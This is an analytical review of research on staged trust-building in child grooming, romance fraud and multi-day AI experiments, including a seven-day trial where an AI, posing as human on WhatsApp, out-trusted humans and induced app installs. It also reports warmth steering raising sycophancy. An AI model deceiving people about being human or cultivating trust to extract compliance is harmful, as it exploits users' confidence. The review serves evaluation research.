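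Some items would also be hard to find in a chat log. All nine selection items describe the child or the child's family (for example, the child is lonely or lacks supervision), so they have the same drawback as the first stage of Whitty's fraud model.

*The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version* (Winters and Jeglic, 2021) turned the model into a questionnaire for victims and piloted it with 115 adults who had been abused as children. In *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors*, 99% of adults who reported childhood abuse said they had experienced at least one of the 42 behaviours, and the average was 15. Earlier studies had estimated that 30% to 45% of abusers groom their victims. The low threshold probably explains much of the gap, since one behaviour, such as complimenting the child, would be enough to count. The 99% figure alone also doesn't show that the list distinguishes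 abusers from other adults, because many people who were never abused also had attentive adults in their childhood.

### Order and speed in transcripts

Black and colleagues tested O'Connell's order of grooming stages on 44 chat transcripts from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. All 44 offenders were later convicted. Contact lasted 8.75 days on average and ranged from 1 to 47 days. The researchers split each transcript into five parts of equal word count, one for each stage, and had a program count the kinds of words they expected in each.

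The stages did not match the parts. Friendship and relationship words were about as common at the end as at the beginning. Risk-assessment words, which should have peaked in the third part, were more common in the first two. Only exclusivity words came close to the predicted pattern, with more in the third and fourth parts than in the first.

Dividing a transcript into equal fifths could miss a real sequence of stages, because offenders might go through them in order but spend very different amounts of time on each. The word lists were also crude, with "mother", "kitchen" and "sad" all counting towards risk assessment. The researchers therefore also coded eight strategies by hand and recorded where each first appeared. Of the 37 offenders who asked about the parents' schedule, 15 did so in the first fifth and about two-thirds had done so by the end of the second fifth. Of the 39 who used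 flattery, 32 began in the first fifth.

Looking at when each tactic first appears is also biased, because frequent tactics tend to appear early by chance. If an offender flattered a child ten times at random points in a conversation, there would be an 89% chance of at least one instance in the first fifth. The early flattery is therefore weak evidence about the order of tactics. The early risk assessment is more convincing because both methods found it. It also makes sense, since an offender worried about a police sting would want to check for one before spending time on the conversation.

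The volunteers wanted to catch offenders, so they played along and often invited the man to their house. He met less resistance than he might have from a child. Powell and colleagues avoided this problem by using 38 chat logs between convicted offenders and real victims aged 13 to 15, supplied by two Australian police organisations. Contact lasted from 1 to 174 days, with a median of 16 and a mean of 41.

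The researchers sorted the offenders' messages into 72 tactics and grouped these into eight "moves" by function, such as defining the relationship or seeking contact. They found no clear progression between moves and called the order haphazard. Sexual requests often came early, sometimes at first contact. When a child resisted, the offender would apologise, reassure or apply pressure. This move made up 15% of the total, and more than half the time it came directly after a sexual exchange. The fraudsters Whitty studied also went back to grooming after a refusal.

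The offenders also fell into three groups. Twenty were impetuous and averaged fewer than three sessions with the child. Thirteen, whom the researchers called opportunistic, averaged about seven. The remaining five averaged more than 13 sessions, insisted on secrecy and made elaborate plans to meet. This last group most resembles the patient fraudster, but five cases are too few to establish a typical sequence. Police evidence may also over-represent offenders who made explicit requests early, because those requests make a case easy to prosecute.

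Other studies also found that offenders vary in their approach. Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech examined 29 transcripts of 22 interactions between five offenders and real victims, and found both direct and indirect approaches. *Online groomer typology scheme* sorted 101 conversations with adults posing as minors into five profiles. One profile consisted of a single man who had built no rapport, and the researchers excluded him from further analysis as an outlier.

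The fastest cases take minutes. The Independent reported that in Swansea University research with adult volunteers posing as children, one offender mentioned sex after two minutes and one arranged a meeting after 18. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2023 Data* (2023) gives 45 minutes as the average time for a child playing online games to be locked into a "high-risk grooming conversation", and 19 seconds as the minimum. Both figures come from a company, Crisp, and are given without a sample size. Nobody can build much trust in 19 seconds, so the minimum may depend more on what Crisp counts as high-risk than on how quickly grooming happens.

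Whether an offender who asks for sexual contact at once is grooming depends on the definition. *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* uses the term only for a process of establishing a relationship, and treats one-off attempts at sexual contact as solicitation. Under that definition, he is not a groomer who skipped the early stages. The choice of definition affects how common the stages seem to be, but under either one, some offenders make harmful requests without first building a relationship.

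### Detecting phases from evidence

Researchers who run a multi-day test should therefore identify phases by what the AI and the target do, not by the date. Suppose they label the first week of a two-week test "trust-building" and the second week "request". They would then record a favour the AI asks for on the second day as trust-building, and a second week the AI spends repairing trust after a refusal as a request.

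A better record would give the time of each phase marker (an observable event or pattern that indicates a phase) and allow phases to overlap, recur or never occur. Black and colleagues' results suggest using markers that record whether a strategy occurred rather than how often. Their two coders agreed fairly well on whether a strategy occurred in a transcript (kappas of 0.72 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between their counts of how often it occurred was as low as 0.34 for some strategies.

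Coders also need to identify trust-building by its content. If they label everything before the first request as trust-building, the phases will by definition always appear in the expected order.

Researchers can still schedule a request. The partner might make the same request on day three for half the participants and on day ten for the other half, to test whether longer acquaintance increases compliance. The schedule would fix how long each pair had been talking, but researchers would need to check separately whether trust had formed by then.

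### The hindsight problem

Even a well-defined marker of grooming may look sinister only to someone who already knows that abuse followed. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, tested this with 526 students, who each read one of three versions of a short story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy's baseball team. In the first, John behaved in ways that the literature associates with grooming, such as always offering the boy a lift home. The second added to this that he was later convicted of abusing 20 children. In the third, he behaved unremarkably.

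The students rated the likelihood that John was a child molester from 0 to 100. The average was 17 for the unremarkable version and 31 for the grooming version. Those who knew about the conviction were told to ignore it and say what they would have estimated without it, and their average was 61. Because the researchers had assigned the stories at random, this group would probably have averaged around 31 if they hadn't read about the conviction, so knowing the outcome roughly doubled what they thought they would have estimated. *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022) also found higher ratings among people who were told that abuse had occurred.

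The rise from 17 to 31 suggests that people can notice something beforehand, but a follow-up found a smaller difference. For *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), the same two researchers gave 393 students a story with no grooming, with one of four stages, or with all four. The average rating was 13 with no grooming and 17 with all four stages, and the differences among the six groups were not statistically significant. The new stories left out some conspicuous behaviour, including physical contact that many students in the first study had picked out as inappropriate. Students in the first study may have been reacting to a few such details rather than to the whole pattern.

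Some readers may still notice the pattern. When the students rated whether John would abuse the boy in future, the ratings averaged 8 with no grooming and 18 with all four stages. The overall test across the six groups was again not significant, and the researchers did not directly compare those two. Ratings varied widely in the group that read about all four stages, which is consistent with a few readers becoming very suspicious while most did not. The participants in both studies attended a university that specialises in criminal justice, so other people might well notice less.

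Hindsight can also enter the data before anyone analyses them. *Obstacles in the Process of Dealing With Child Sexual Abuse* draws on survivors' reports to a German inquiry, and it codes behaviour as grooming only where survivors described it as manipulative, often in retrospect. This respects the survivors' judgement, but the resulting list can't show how the behaviour would have looked at the time. Whitty's interviews with fraud victims have the same weakness.

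In a multi-day test, the coders should therefore not know whether the target eventually complied or which instructions the AI had. They should also read ordinary relationships mixed in with the manipulative ones, because a marker that is also common in ordinary relationships can be nearly useless when manipulation is rare. If one relationship in a hundred is manipulative, and the partner asks about the target's family in 90% of manipulative relationships and 50% of ordinary ones, then fewer than 2% of the relationships with this marker are manipulative. Winters and colleagues sensibly recommend looking for several behaviours together, but the students who read about all four stages at once were still not very suspicious.

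### From children to adults and AI

In *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming*, Elliott makes the best case for applying these models more widely, proposing a universal model for any illicit goal that requires another person's compliance. In its first phase, the offender builds rapport, offers incentives, lowers inhibitions and manages the risk of exposure. In the second, the offender uses those gains to introduce the real aim. This would describe romance baiting quite well. But Elliott developed the model through a theoretical review that combined earlier models, so it gives a reason to expect similar functions in adult cases but no data on them.

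Differences between children and adults affect how manipulation can be measured. A sexual request to a child is wrong however the child feels about it, so researchers have a clear event to look for. An adult may freely choose to lend money to a new friend or keep a romance private, so a test has to examine how the partner obtained that agreement. Much of the Sexual Grooming Model also concerns getting past parents and institutions, but a person who opens a companion app has already given it access, and usually no one is responsible for supervising the conversation.

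The timings are unlikely to carry over to AI either. Many of the offenders hurried because they wanted immediate gratification, and they assessed risk early because they feared arrest. An AI's pace would depend on its training, its instructions and how often the target writes. It could also be manipulative without ever asking who else is at home. The students in the first vignette study most readily noticed physical contact and attempts to be alone with the child, but an AI can't touch anyone, and most people already use AI in private chats.

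Intention is a harder problem because, according to Winters and colleagues, grooming differs from normal care in its underlying intention, which observers can't see. In an experiment, researchers can give an AI a hidden goal and compare it with one that has none. But a commercial companion may have no hidden goal. It could flatter its users and discourage them from seeing their friends simply because training rewarded longer conversations, even if no one at the company planned to exploit them.

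## What changes when the same person talks to an AI for weeks

One-session tests miss staged trust-building because the AI is still a stranger when it tries to influence someone. A fraudster can spend weeks getting to know a target before asking for anything. There are four reasons to expect a longer test to add something, though an AI might gain less from those weeks than a fraudster does, and the test might add little. Several experiments in which people talked to chatbots for about a month let us check most of these reasons.

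### Four reasons for a longer test

Trust, disclosures and commitments build up over weeks of conversation. After six days of chatting with a new online friend, a man has more to lose from a quarrel than he did on the first day, and the friend knows more about what he wants. Researchers can write a shared history into the instructions for a single session, but the participant won't have experienced it.

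Measures can also move in opposite directions over time. Someone may enjoy an AI's company a little less each week and still find it harder to give up. In that case, a measurement taken after the first chat would mislead researchers about both the direction and the size of the change.

The harmful request in a romance fraud comes after weeks or months of grooming, so a test that stops after an hour would cover only the friendly conversation before it. Researchers can move the request into the first conversation, but then they are no longer testing a request made after weeks of building trust.

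The people who still talk to an AI after several weeks are a selected group, and a one-session test can't identify them. This selection also makes a multi-day test harder to interpret. Average trust could rise between the first week and the fourth simply because the people with little trust have left.

### A month of conversations with a warmer or colder AI

Few experiments can check these reasons, and some that study "repeated" interaction take place in one sitting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had five short conversations in a single session. The researchers acknowledge that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have substantially different effects.

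In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happens when an AI tries to form a relationship with its user. They call this relationship-seeking behaviour, and it includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

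To control the amount of this behaviour, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activations of the open model Llama-3.1-70B as it produced its replies. Adding the vector at full strength made the model warm and sociable. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal, and at zero the model behaved as usual. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths: -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

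The researchers steered the model instead of writing "be friendly" into its instructions, because a participant who has twenty conversations with an AI has twenty chances to persuade it to drop its role. When they simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, models with a written persona shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

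However, the vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% across a range of vector strengths slightly wider than the one in the experiment. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from sycophancy.

The researchers randomised two other features. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated UK policy. Half had an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the others had one that started afresh each day.

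A separate study of brief contact served as the comparison. Its 1,506 participants came from the same recruitment pool, had one session with the AI, and answered a follow-up survey about a month later without talking to it again.

### Less enjoyment, more attachment

The table compares participants whose AI sought a relationship (strengths above zero) with those whose AI avoided one (strengths below zero). Participants gave all the ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

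| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed stable |
| Sad that the conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
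| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

Participants with a relationship-seeking AI at first found it more engaging than the other group found the cold one, but this advantage had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session. Ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell slightly, while ratings of the cold one rose. Over the same weeks, separation distress increased, measured by asking participants each Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended. This is good evidence that different measures can move in opposite directions. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking AI and missed the rise in separation distress.

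The rise in distress is harder to interpret than the fall in enjoyment. It came mainly from the last week, when participants were finishing for good, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than growing steadily more attached. But all the groups faced the same ending, so that alone doesn't explain why distress rose slightly more steeply with relationship-seeking AI. Perhaps the ending affected people more if they already felt closer to the AI.

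The average pattern can also be one that few people follow. Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant and found that 45% came to like the AI more and miss it more, while 23% came to like it less but miss it more. The researchers treat liking the AI less but missing it more as a sign of dependency. With relationship-seeking AI, about one extra person in every 23 showed this combination. The difference was one extra person in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI were compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so it includes people who changed very little.

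Engagement, separation distress and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the AI was moderately warm, and participants reacted less well to the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than that peak level. A test that compares only a cold AI with an extremely affectionate one could therefore underestimate the effects of a moderately warm one.

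The evidence that effects build up over weeks is mixed. People who discussed emotional topics felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. The gap between the two groups in reliance, which covers acting on the AI's advice and wanting to consult it between sessions, grew from 7 points to 10. But people felt less understood over time, and they had mostly decided within a week whether the AI was more like a friend or a tool. Some parts of a relationship apparently form early enough for a one-week test to detect them.

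People can also become more accepting of an AI's judgement over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants had repeated conversations with an AI about possible fake news over a month. Their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week four, with most of the rise in the first two weeks. It is reasonable to agree more often with an adviser who has been helpful, but a manipulator would hope for the same change. The study found no sign that participants' independent thinking had improved over the same period.

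### One session against a month

The single-exposure study should show whether a month of contact has effects that one session can't. After a month of conversations, people with a relationship-seeking AI were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with a relationship-avoiding one. After one session, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Beliefs about whether AI is really conscious followed the same pattern, differing by 4.9 points after a month and 0.9 after one session.

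These comparisons don't separate how often people talked to the AI from how recently they did. The daily users answered the questions at their final session, right after talking to the AI, while the single-session users answered about a month after their only conversation. A short-lived effect of the latest conversation could therefore produce the same results.

The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it at the end of a session. The researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. Participants received a fixed wage, so they weren't paid for the extra time it took to say goodbye. After a month, 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds were 2.02 times as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group stayed.

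Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the difference might not be due to the month of contact. Someone who signs up for twenty conversations with an AI may be keener on AI, or more conscientious, than someone who signs up for one. The month-long results also leave out people who dropped out before the last day. The strength of the steering was related to saying goodbye after a month but not after one session, which is stronger evidence that the month of contact made a difference. A difference between the two samples could explain why one group said goodbye more often overall, but it would not so easily explain why the strength of the steering mattered in only one of them.

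Even so, saying goodbye is an ambiguous sign of attachment. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest AI, so the average rates for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI did not differ significantly. Some people may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity.

### A disclosed AI with nothing to sell

The experiment shows that some of the conditions a fraudster tries to create, such as attachment and comfort with sharing personal thoughts, can develop in conversations with an AI. It doesn't show that the AI could have exploited anyone. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and although it argued for one side in the policy debates, it had no exploitative aim and made no harmful request. The experiment therefore can't test whether a harmful request works better when it comes late.

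The participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and continuing with the study. Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper. The charity task comes closest to a request for money, and its results could show whether people became more willing to give as the weeks passed. A different experiment, which ran for seven days, ended with a request from the partner.

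Whether people know they are talking to an AI probably affects the results. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that participants felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the AI was labelled as human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, which appears to describe the same research, attributes the closeness partly to the AI sharing personal details, because participants responded by sharing their own. An AI has no personal life, so a disguised one has to invent these details. If people hold back from an AI they recognise, the month-long experiments may understate what a disguised AI could achieve. The experiments are a better guide to companion apps, whose users know they are talking to software.

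### Talk2AI: four weekly arguments

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), an Italian study, measured opinions instead of attachment. In the spring of 2025, 770 adults each had four conversations with the same model, one a week, of ten turns each. Each person kept to one topic throughout, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The conversations were more like arguments than friendship, because the researchers secretly instructed the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and never let the participant change the subject, and they gave participants prompts for challenging the model.

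In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants after each conversation how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how much it had felt like talking to a human. Participants' convictions stayed close to where they had started, while their ratings of opinion change and humanness moved more. Participants who trusted language models more also reported more opinion change.

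The researchers conclude that repeated conversations change people's impressions of the AI, and of its influence on them, more readily than their convictions. This is open to doubt because participants began each conversation by writing out their position, so by the third week the phrase "your initial arguments" in the questions could have meant the arguments from that day's chat. Someone who had changed position in the second week could then have reported complete confidence in the new one. The study also had no comparison group without an AI, and its only measure of behaviour was a hypothetical €100 to divide with a charity. The study is suggestive evidence that arguing with the same model four times does not weaken people's convictions, but it doesn't show what happens when the model has been kind to them over those weeks.

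Talk2AI also shows how much selection can occur in a month. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after quality checks. Because they analysed the same 770 people each week, dropouts could not create a false trend in the averages. But the results may not hold for the more than two-thirds who did not finish, some of whom may have left because they disliked being contradicted by an AI.

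In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing weeks. High retention makes the comparison between a warm and a cold AI more reliable, and dropout did not differ between the groups. But paying participants also makes the experiment less like a real relationship, since some of them presumably kept talking to an AI they would otherwise have ignored. People who keep talking to a fraudster do so without being paid, and they may respond quite differently from the average paid participant. A multi-day trial needs a plan for handling dropout before it starts.

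### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Over the four weeks, participants became less lonely but also spent less time socialising with other people.

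Participants became less lonely but also socialised less, so whether a researcher called the chatbot beneficial or worried about isolation might have depended on which of the two they measured. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without one.

A revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. The trial did not randomise how long anyone talked beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may create dependence, but people inclined to become dependent may also use a chatbot more.

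*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a companion chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI. These results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a friendly AI harms most people. They are less informative about manipulation, because a target may feel well until the manipulator asks for something. For example, a romance fraud victim might have reported feeling less lonely than usual the day before making the first payment.

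### The case against longer tests

If accumulation matters, an AI should have more influence when it remembers its user. But Kirk and colleagues found mostly null effects of memory, even though participants noticed it. Participants whose AI had a memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the others. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend but had no overall effect on how engaging people found it. Warmth made the AI seem more personalised even to people whose AI had no memory.

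This is a problem for the simplest version of the accumulation argument, in which the AI gains influence by learning about its target. It is less of a problem for a version that depends on what the target remembers. A man can grow attached to a forgetful partner because his own habits and disclosures carry over from day to day. The AI in this experiment also had little use for what it knew. Fraudsters use what they learn to decide what to ask for, so memory might matter more in a test where the AI asks the target for something.

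A stronger objection is that some exploitation doesn't take weeks, as the fastest grooming cases show. An AI that can obtain a harmful commitment in one conversation will fail a one-session test, so there would be little reason to give an AI the month-long test before it passes the shorter one.

The effects of persuasion also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in single conversations about UK policy. The AI changed people's attitudes more than any group of humans did. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their views again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from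 zero.

Behaviour followed a similar course in another of their experiments, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either conversation on donations.

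In other studies, effects also last for a while and then shrink, though *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that long follow-ups are rare. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, people talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about legal kidney markets or free trade. Most of the attitude changes lasted a week, but in later surveys only arguments told as stories were still effective.

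### Lasting effects and growing effects

All of these follow-ups measured persistence, which is how much of an effect remains after a single conversation. Staged trust-building depends on build-up, which is how much each new conversation adds to what the earlier ones left. An effect that fades quickly can still build up if the conversations are frequent enough, so fading is less reassuring when a manipulator has more than one conversation.

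Suppose each conversation moves a person's attitude by 10 points, and half of any shift fades each week. Four weeks after a single conversation, about 0.6 points would remain. With weekly conversations, the shift would be 10 points after the first, 15 after the second, 17.5 after the third and nearly 19 after the fourth, eventually levelling off at 20. In general, if each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* of the existing shift survives until the next one, the total after *n* conversations is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

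The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount is doubtful. People who have already heard the arguments may not change their views again, as the stable convictions in Talk2AI suggest. Later conversations could also become more effective as the partner grows more familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. They also note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust.

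Persistence may not matter much for fraud, because a fraudster only needs the target's trust to last until the payment, whereas a political campaign needs an opinion to last until election day. The donations to Save the Children are a small example. The effect on giving was undetectable months later, but the charity still had the money donated on the first day.

To test whether an AI's influence builds up over time and whether it persists, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. One would talk to the AI every day for two weeks, one only on the first day, one only on the last day, and one would have only a neutral conversation. Researchers would then make the same request to everyone the day after the two weeks ended. Comparing the daily group with the last-day group would show whether influence builds up, because both would have talked to the AI equally recently. Comparing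 the first-day group with the neutral group would show whether influence persists.

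## A seven-day trial of AI and human partners

In a romance-baiting fraud, the target believes the partner is human and eventually has to do something risky. The month-long chatbot experiments had neither feature, but Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam insiders, ran a smaller and shorter trial that had a version of both. For seven days, each participant texted with one AI and one human, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app.

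Participants trusted the AI more than they trusted human partners, and more of them installed the app it suggested. The evidence on trust is fairly good for such a small trial, but the evidence on compliance is weaker because about ten people did what the AI asked and four did what the human asked.

### Two partners on WhatsApp

The trial took place in early 2025, according to Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). Gressel and colleagues published the final paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university in India and networks connected to it. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 withdrew before the end. That left 22 people to analyse, 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with a university degree.

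The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, without calls, voice notes or pictures. Each partner presented as the opposite gender to the participant, but the conversations had to stay platonic. Participants earned a modest payment if they completed all seven days and a final survey.

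Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had based on scam playbooks and victims' chats. Each had a separate profile and agenda, so they did not send the same messages. The AI began with everyday topics and moved on to more personal ones, and on the fourth day it pretended to be ill. On the fifth day it mentioned it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review that app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, and both apps were harmless.

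The request stands in for the moment when a fraudster persuades a target to install a fake investment platform. The ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress and found none.

Because every participant met both partners, an unusually trusting person would give both higher scores. This removes a lot of noise and is the main reason 22 people could be enough to show an effect. But the two conversations could affect each other. A human who replies after two hours may seem colder to someone who is also texting a partner who replies in five minutes, and real targets don't usually rate two new friends side by side.

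### Why a bare chatbot would not have been enough

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI partner's messages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o summarising conversations and stepping in during outages. The researchers built software around these models that performed four functions:

- **Memory:** it carried summaries of earlier days and the latest messages into each new day.
- **Timing:** it paused before replying and kept regular online and offline hours.
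- **Persona:** it gave the partner a life story, an informal way of writing and a plan for each day.
- **Re-contact:** after a long silence, it judged whether the participant would welcome a message and, if so, wrote first.

A chatbot without added software replies at once in long, polished paragraphs, never starts a conversation and carries on the next morning as if no time had passed. Participants would probably have recognised one within a day. Researchers who tested only such a chatbot might have concluded that the models couldn't sustain a relationship while posing as human, even though a competent programmer could add software to fix these problems. A test of what a model could do in a fraudster's hands therefore has to include that software.

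The result therefore reflects the whole system, not just the model. The AI could reply within minutes for most of the day. The human partners texted as part of their regular jobs, which was meant to keep them available, but they are unlikely to have matched that. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from being available more often. This wouldn't matter to a fraudster, since constant availability is one of the benefits of automation. To test whether the model's words build more trust, a researcher would need to give both partners the same reply times.

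The models kept up their human identities throughout, including when participants asked about them. They made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing themselves twice, but participants accepted their excuses.

### More trust, especially emotional trust

At the end of the week, before learning that one partner was an AI, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from three published questionnaires, shortened and partly adapted to online chat. The table compares the ratings of the two partners, and every difference favoured the AI.

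| Scale | What the statements were about | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling connected, more positive or less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
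| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

A p-value of 0.007 means that if people in general trusted the two partners equally, about seven in every thousand trials like this one would show a difference at least this large. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the differences in reliableness and virtual trust were not significant. A strict correction for running five tests lowers the threshold to 0.01. The differences in overall trust and emotional trust are still significant at that level, but the difference in connection is not.

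The effect size is the average difference between the partners divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. (The paper labels these values *r*, which normally means a correlation, but they reproduce the p-values only if they are Cohen's *d*, the measure described here.) If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 would mean that about three in four participants trusted the AI more. Greenberg gives average scores of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, a difference of 0.47 points. Together with the effect size, these scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.80, so the AI's lead could be barely noticeable or quite large.

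The AI did best on the scale about listening and confiding, which fits what participants wrote about it. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". For fraud, reliableness may matter more, because a person about to send money has to believe that the partner will keep a promise. The trial can't rule out an AI advantage in reliableness, since 22 people are too few to consistently detect an effect of 0.4. The virtual trust scale was also crude, because one of its three statements was about whether participants express the same opinions on WhatsApp as in real life, which has nothing to do with either partner.

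The researchers also compared these scores with participants' general trust in other people and concluded that even the human partner had raised trust modestly. That comparison is hard to interpret because they measured general trust with different questions, such as whether most salespeople are honest, and asked them in the same final survey. They didn't measure trust in the partners on the first or fourth day, so the trial can't show how trust grew.

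The study can't show that trust led to compliance either. Participants filled in the survey after the request, and doing a partner a favour might have made them rate that partner more warmly. Gressel and colleagues also don't report whether participants who trusted a partner more were more likely to install that partner's app.

Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but those percentages imply between 2.3 and four times as many. The gap is partly due to the AI replying quickly and writing again after a silence, which draws more messages. The figure is still useful for estimating how much of a target's day such a system could occupy.

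### Recognising the AI in hindsight

Several participants briefly suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, usually because it knew so much. According to Greenberg, only one concluded this without help. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers.

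Gressel and colleagues explain this as hindsight bias, which also affected the students who read about John, the baseball coach. But those students knew who the offender was, while these participants knew only that one of their two partners was an AI. They couldn't have identified the AI through hindsight alone, so they must have used some real difference between the partners. They may simply have chosen the warmer one, because the message revealing the deception described the AI as designed to build trust.

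So participants could tell the partners apart once they had a reason to compare them. People who already suspect that an online stranger could be an AI may notice more than these volunteers did in early 2025. The trial doesn't show how much more, or whether noticing would have stopped them from installing the app.

### Ten people against four

Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. They don't give the underlying counts. With 22 participants, the closest whole numbers are 10 and 4. (Ten out of 22 is 45.45%, so the 46% probably comes from rounding twice.)

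Both proportions are uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human. The intervals overlap, but we can't use the overlap to judge whether the partners differed, because the same people are in both groups.

The right test for paired data uses only participants who complied with one partner and refused the other. A person who installed both apps, or neither, gives no information about which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each remaining participant would be equally likely to have complied with either one. When *b* participants complied only with the AI and a smaller number, *c*, complied only with the human, the p-value is twice the probability of getting *c* or fewer heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses.

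The paper doesn't include the table needed for this test, and several tables fit the totals of 10 and 4:

| Both apps | AI's app only | Human's app only | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The result is significant only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. That could have happened, since some people say yes to most requests. If participants' answers to the two partners were independent, about two people would have installed both apps, and the p-value would be about 0.11. Even in the most favourable case, one more person installing only the human's app would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.13.

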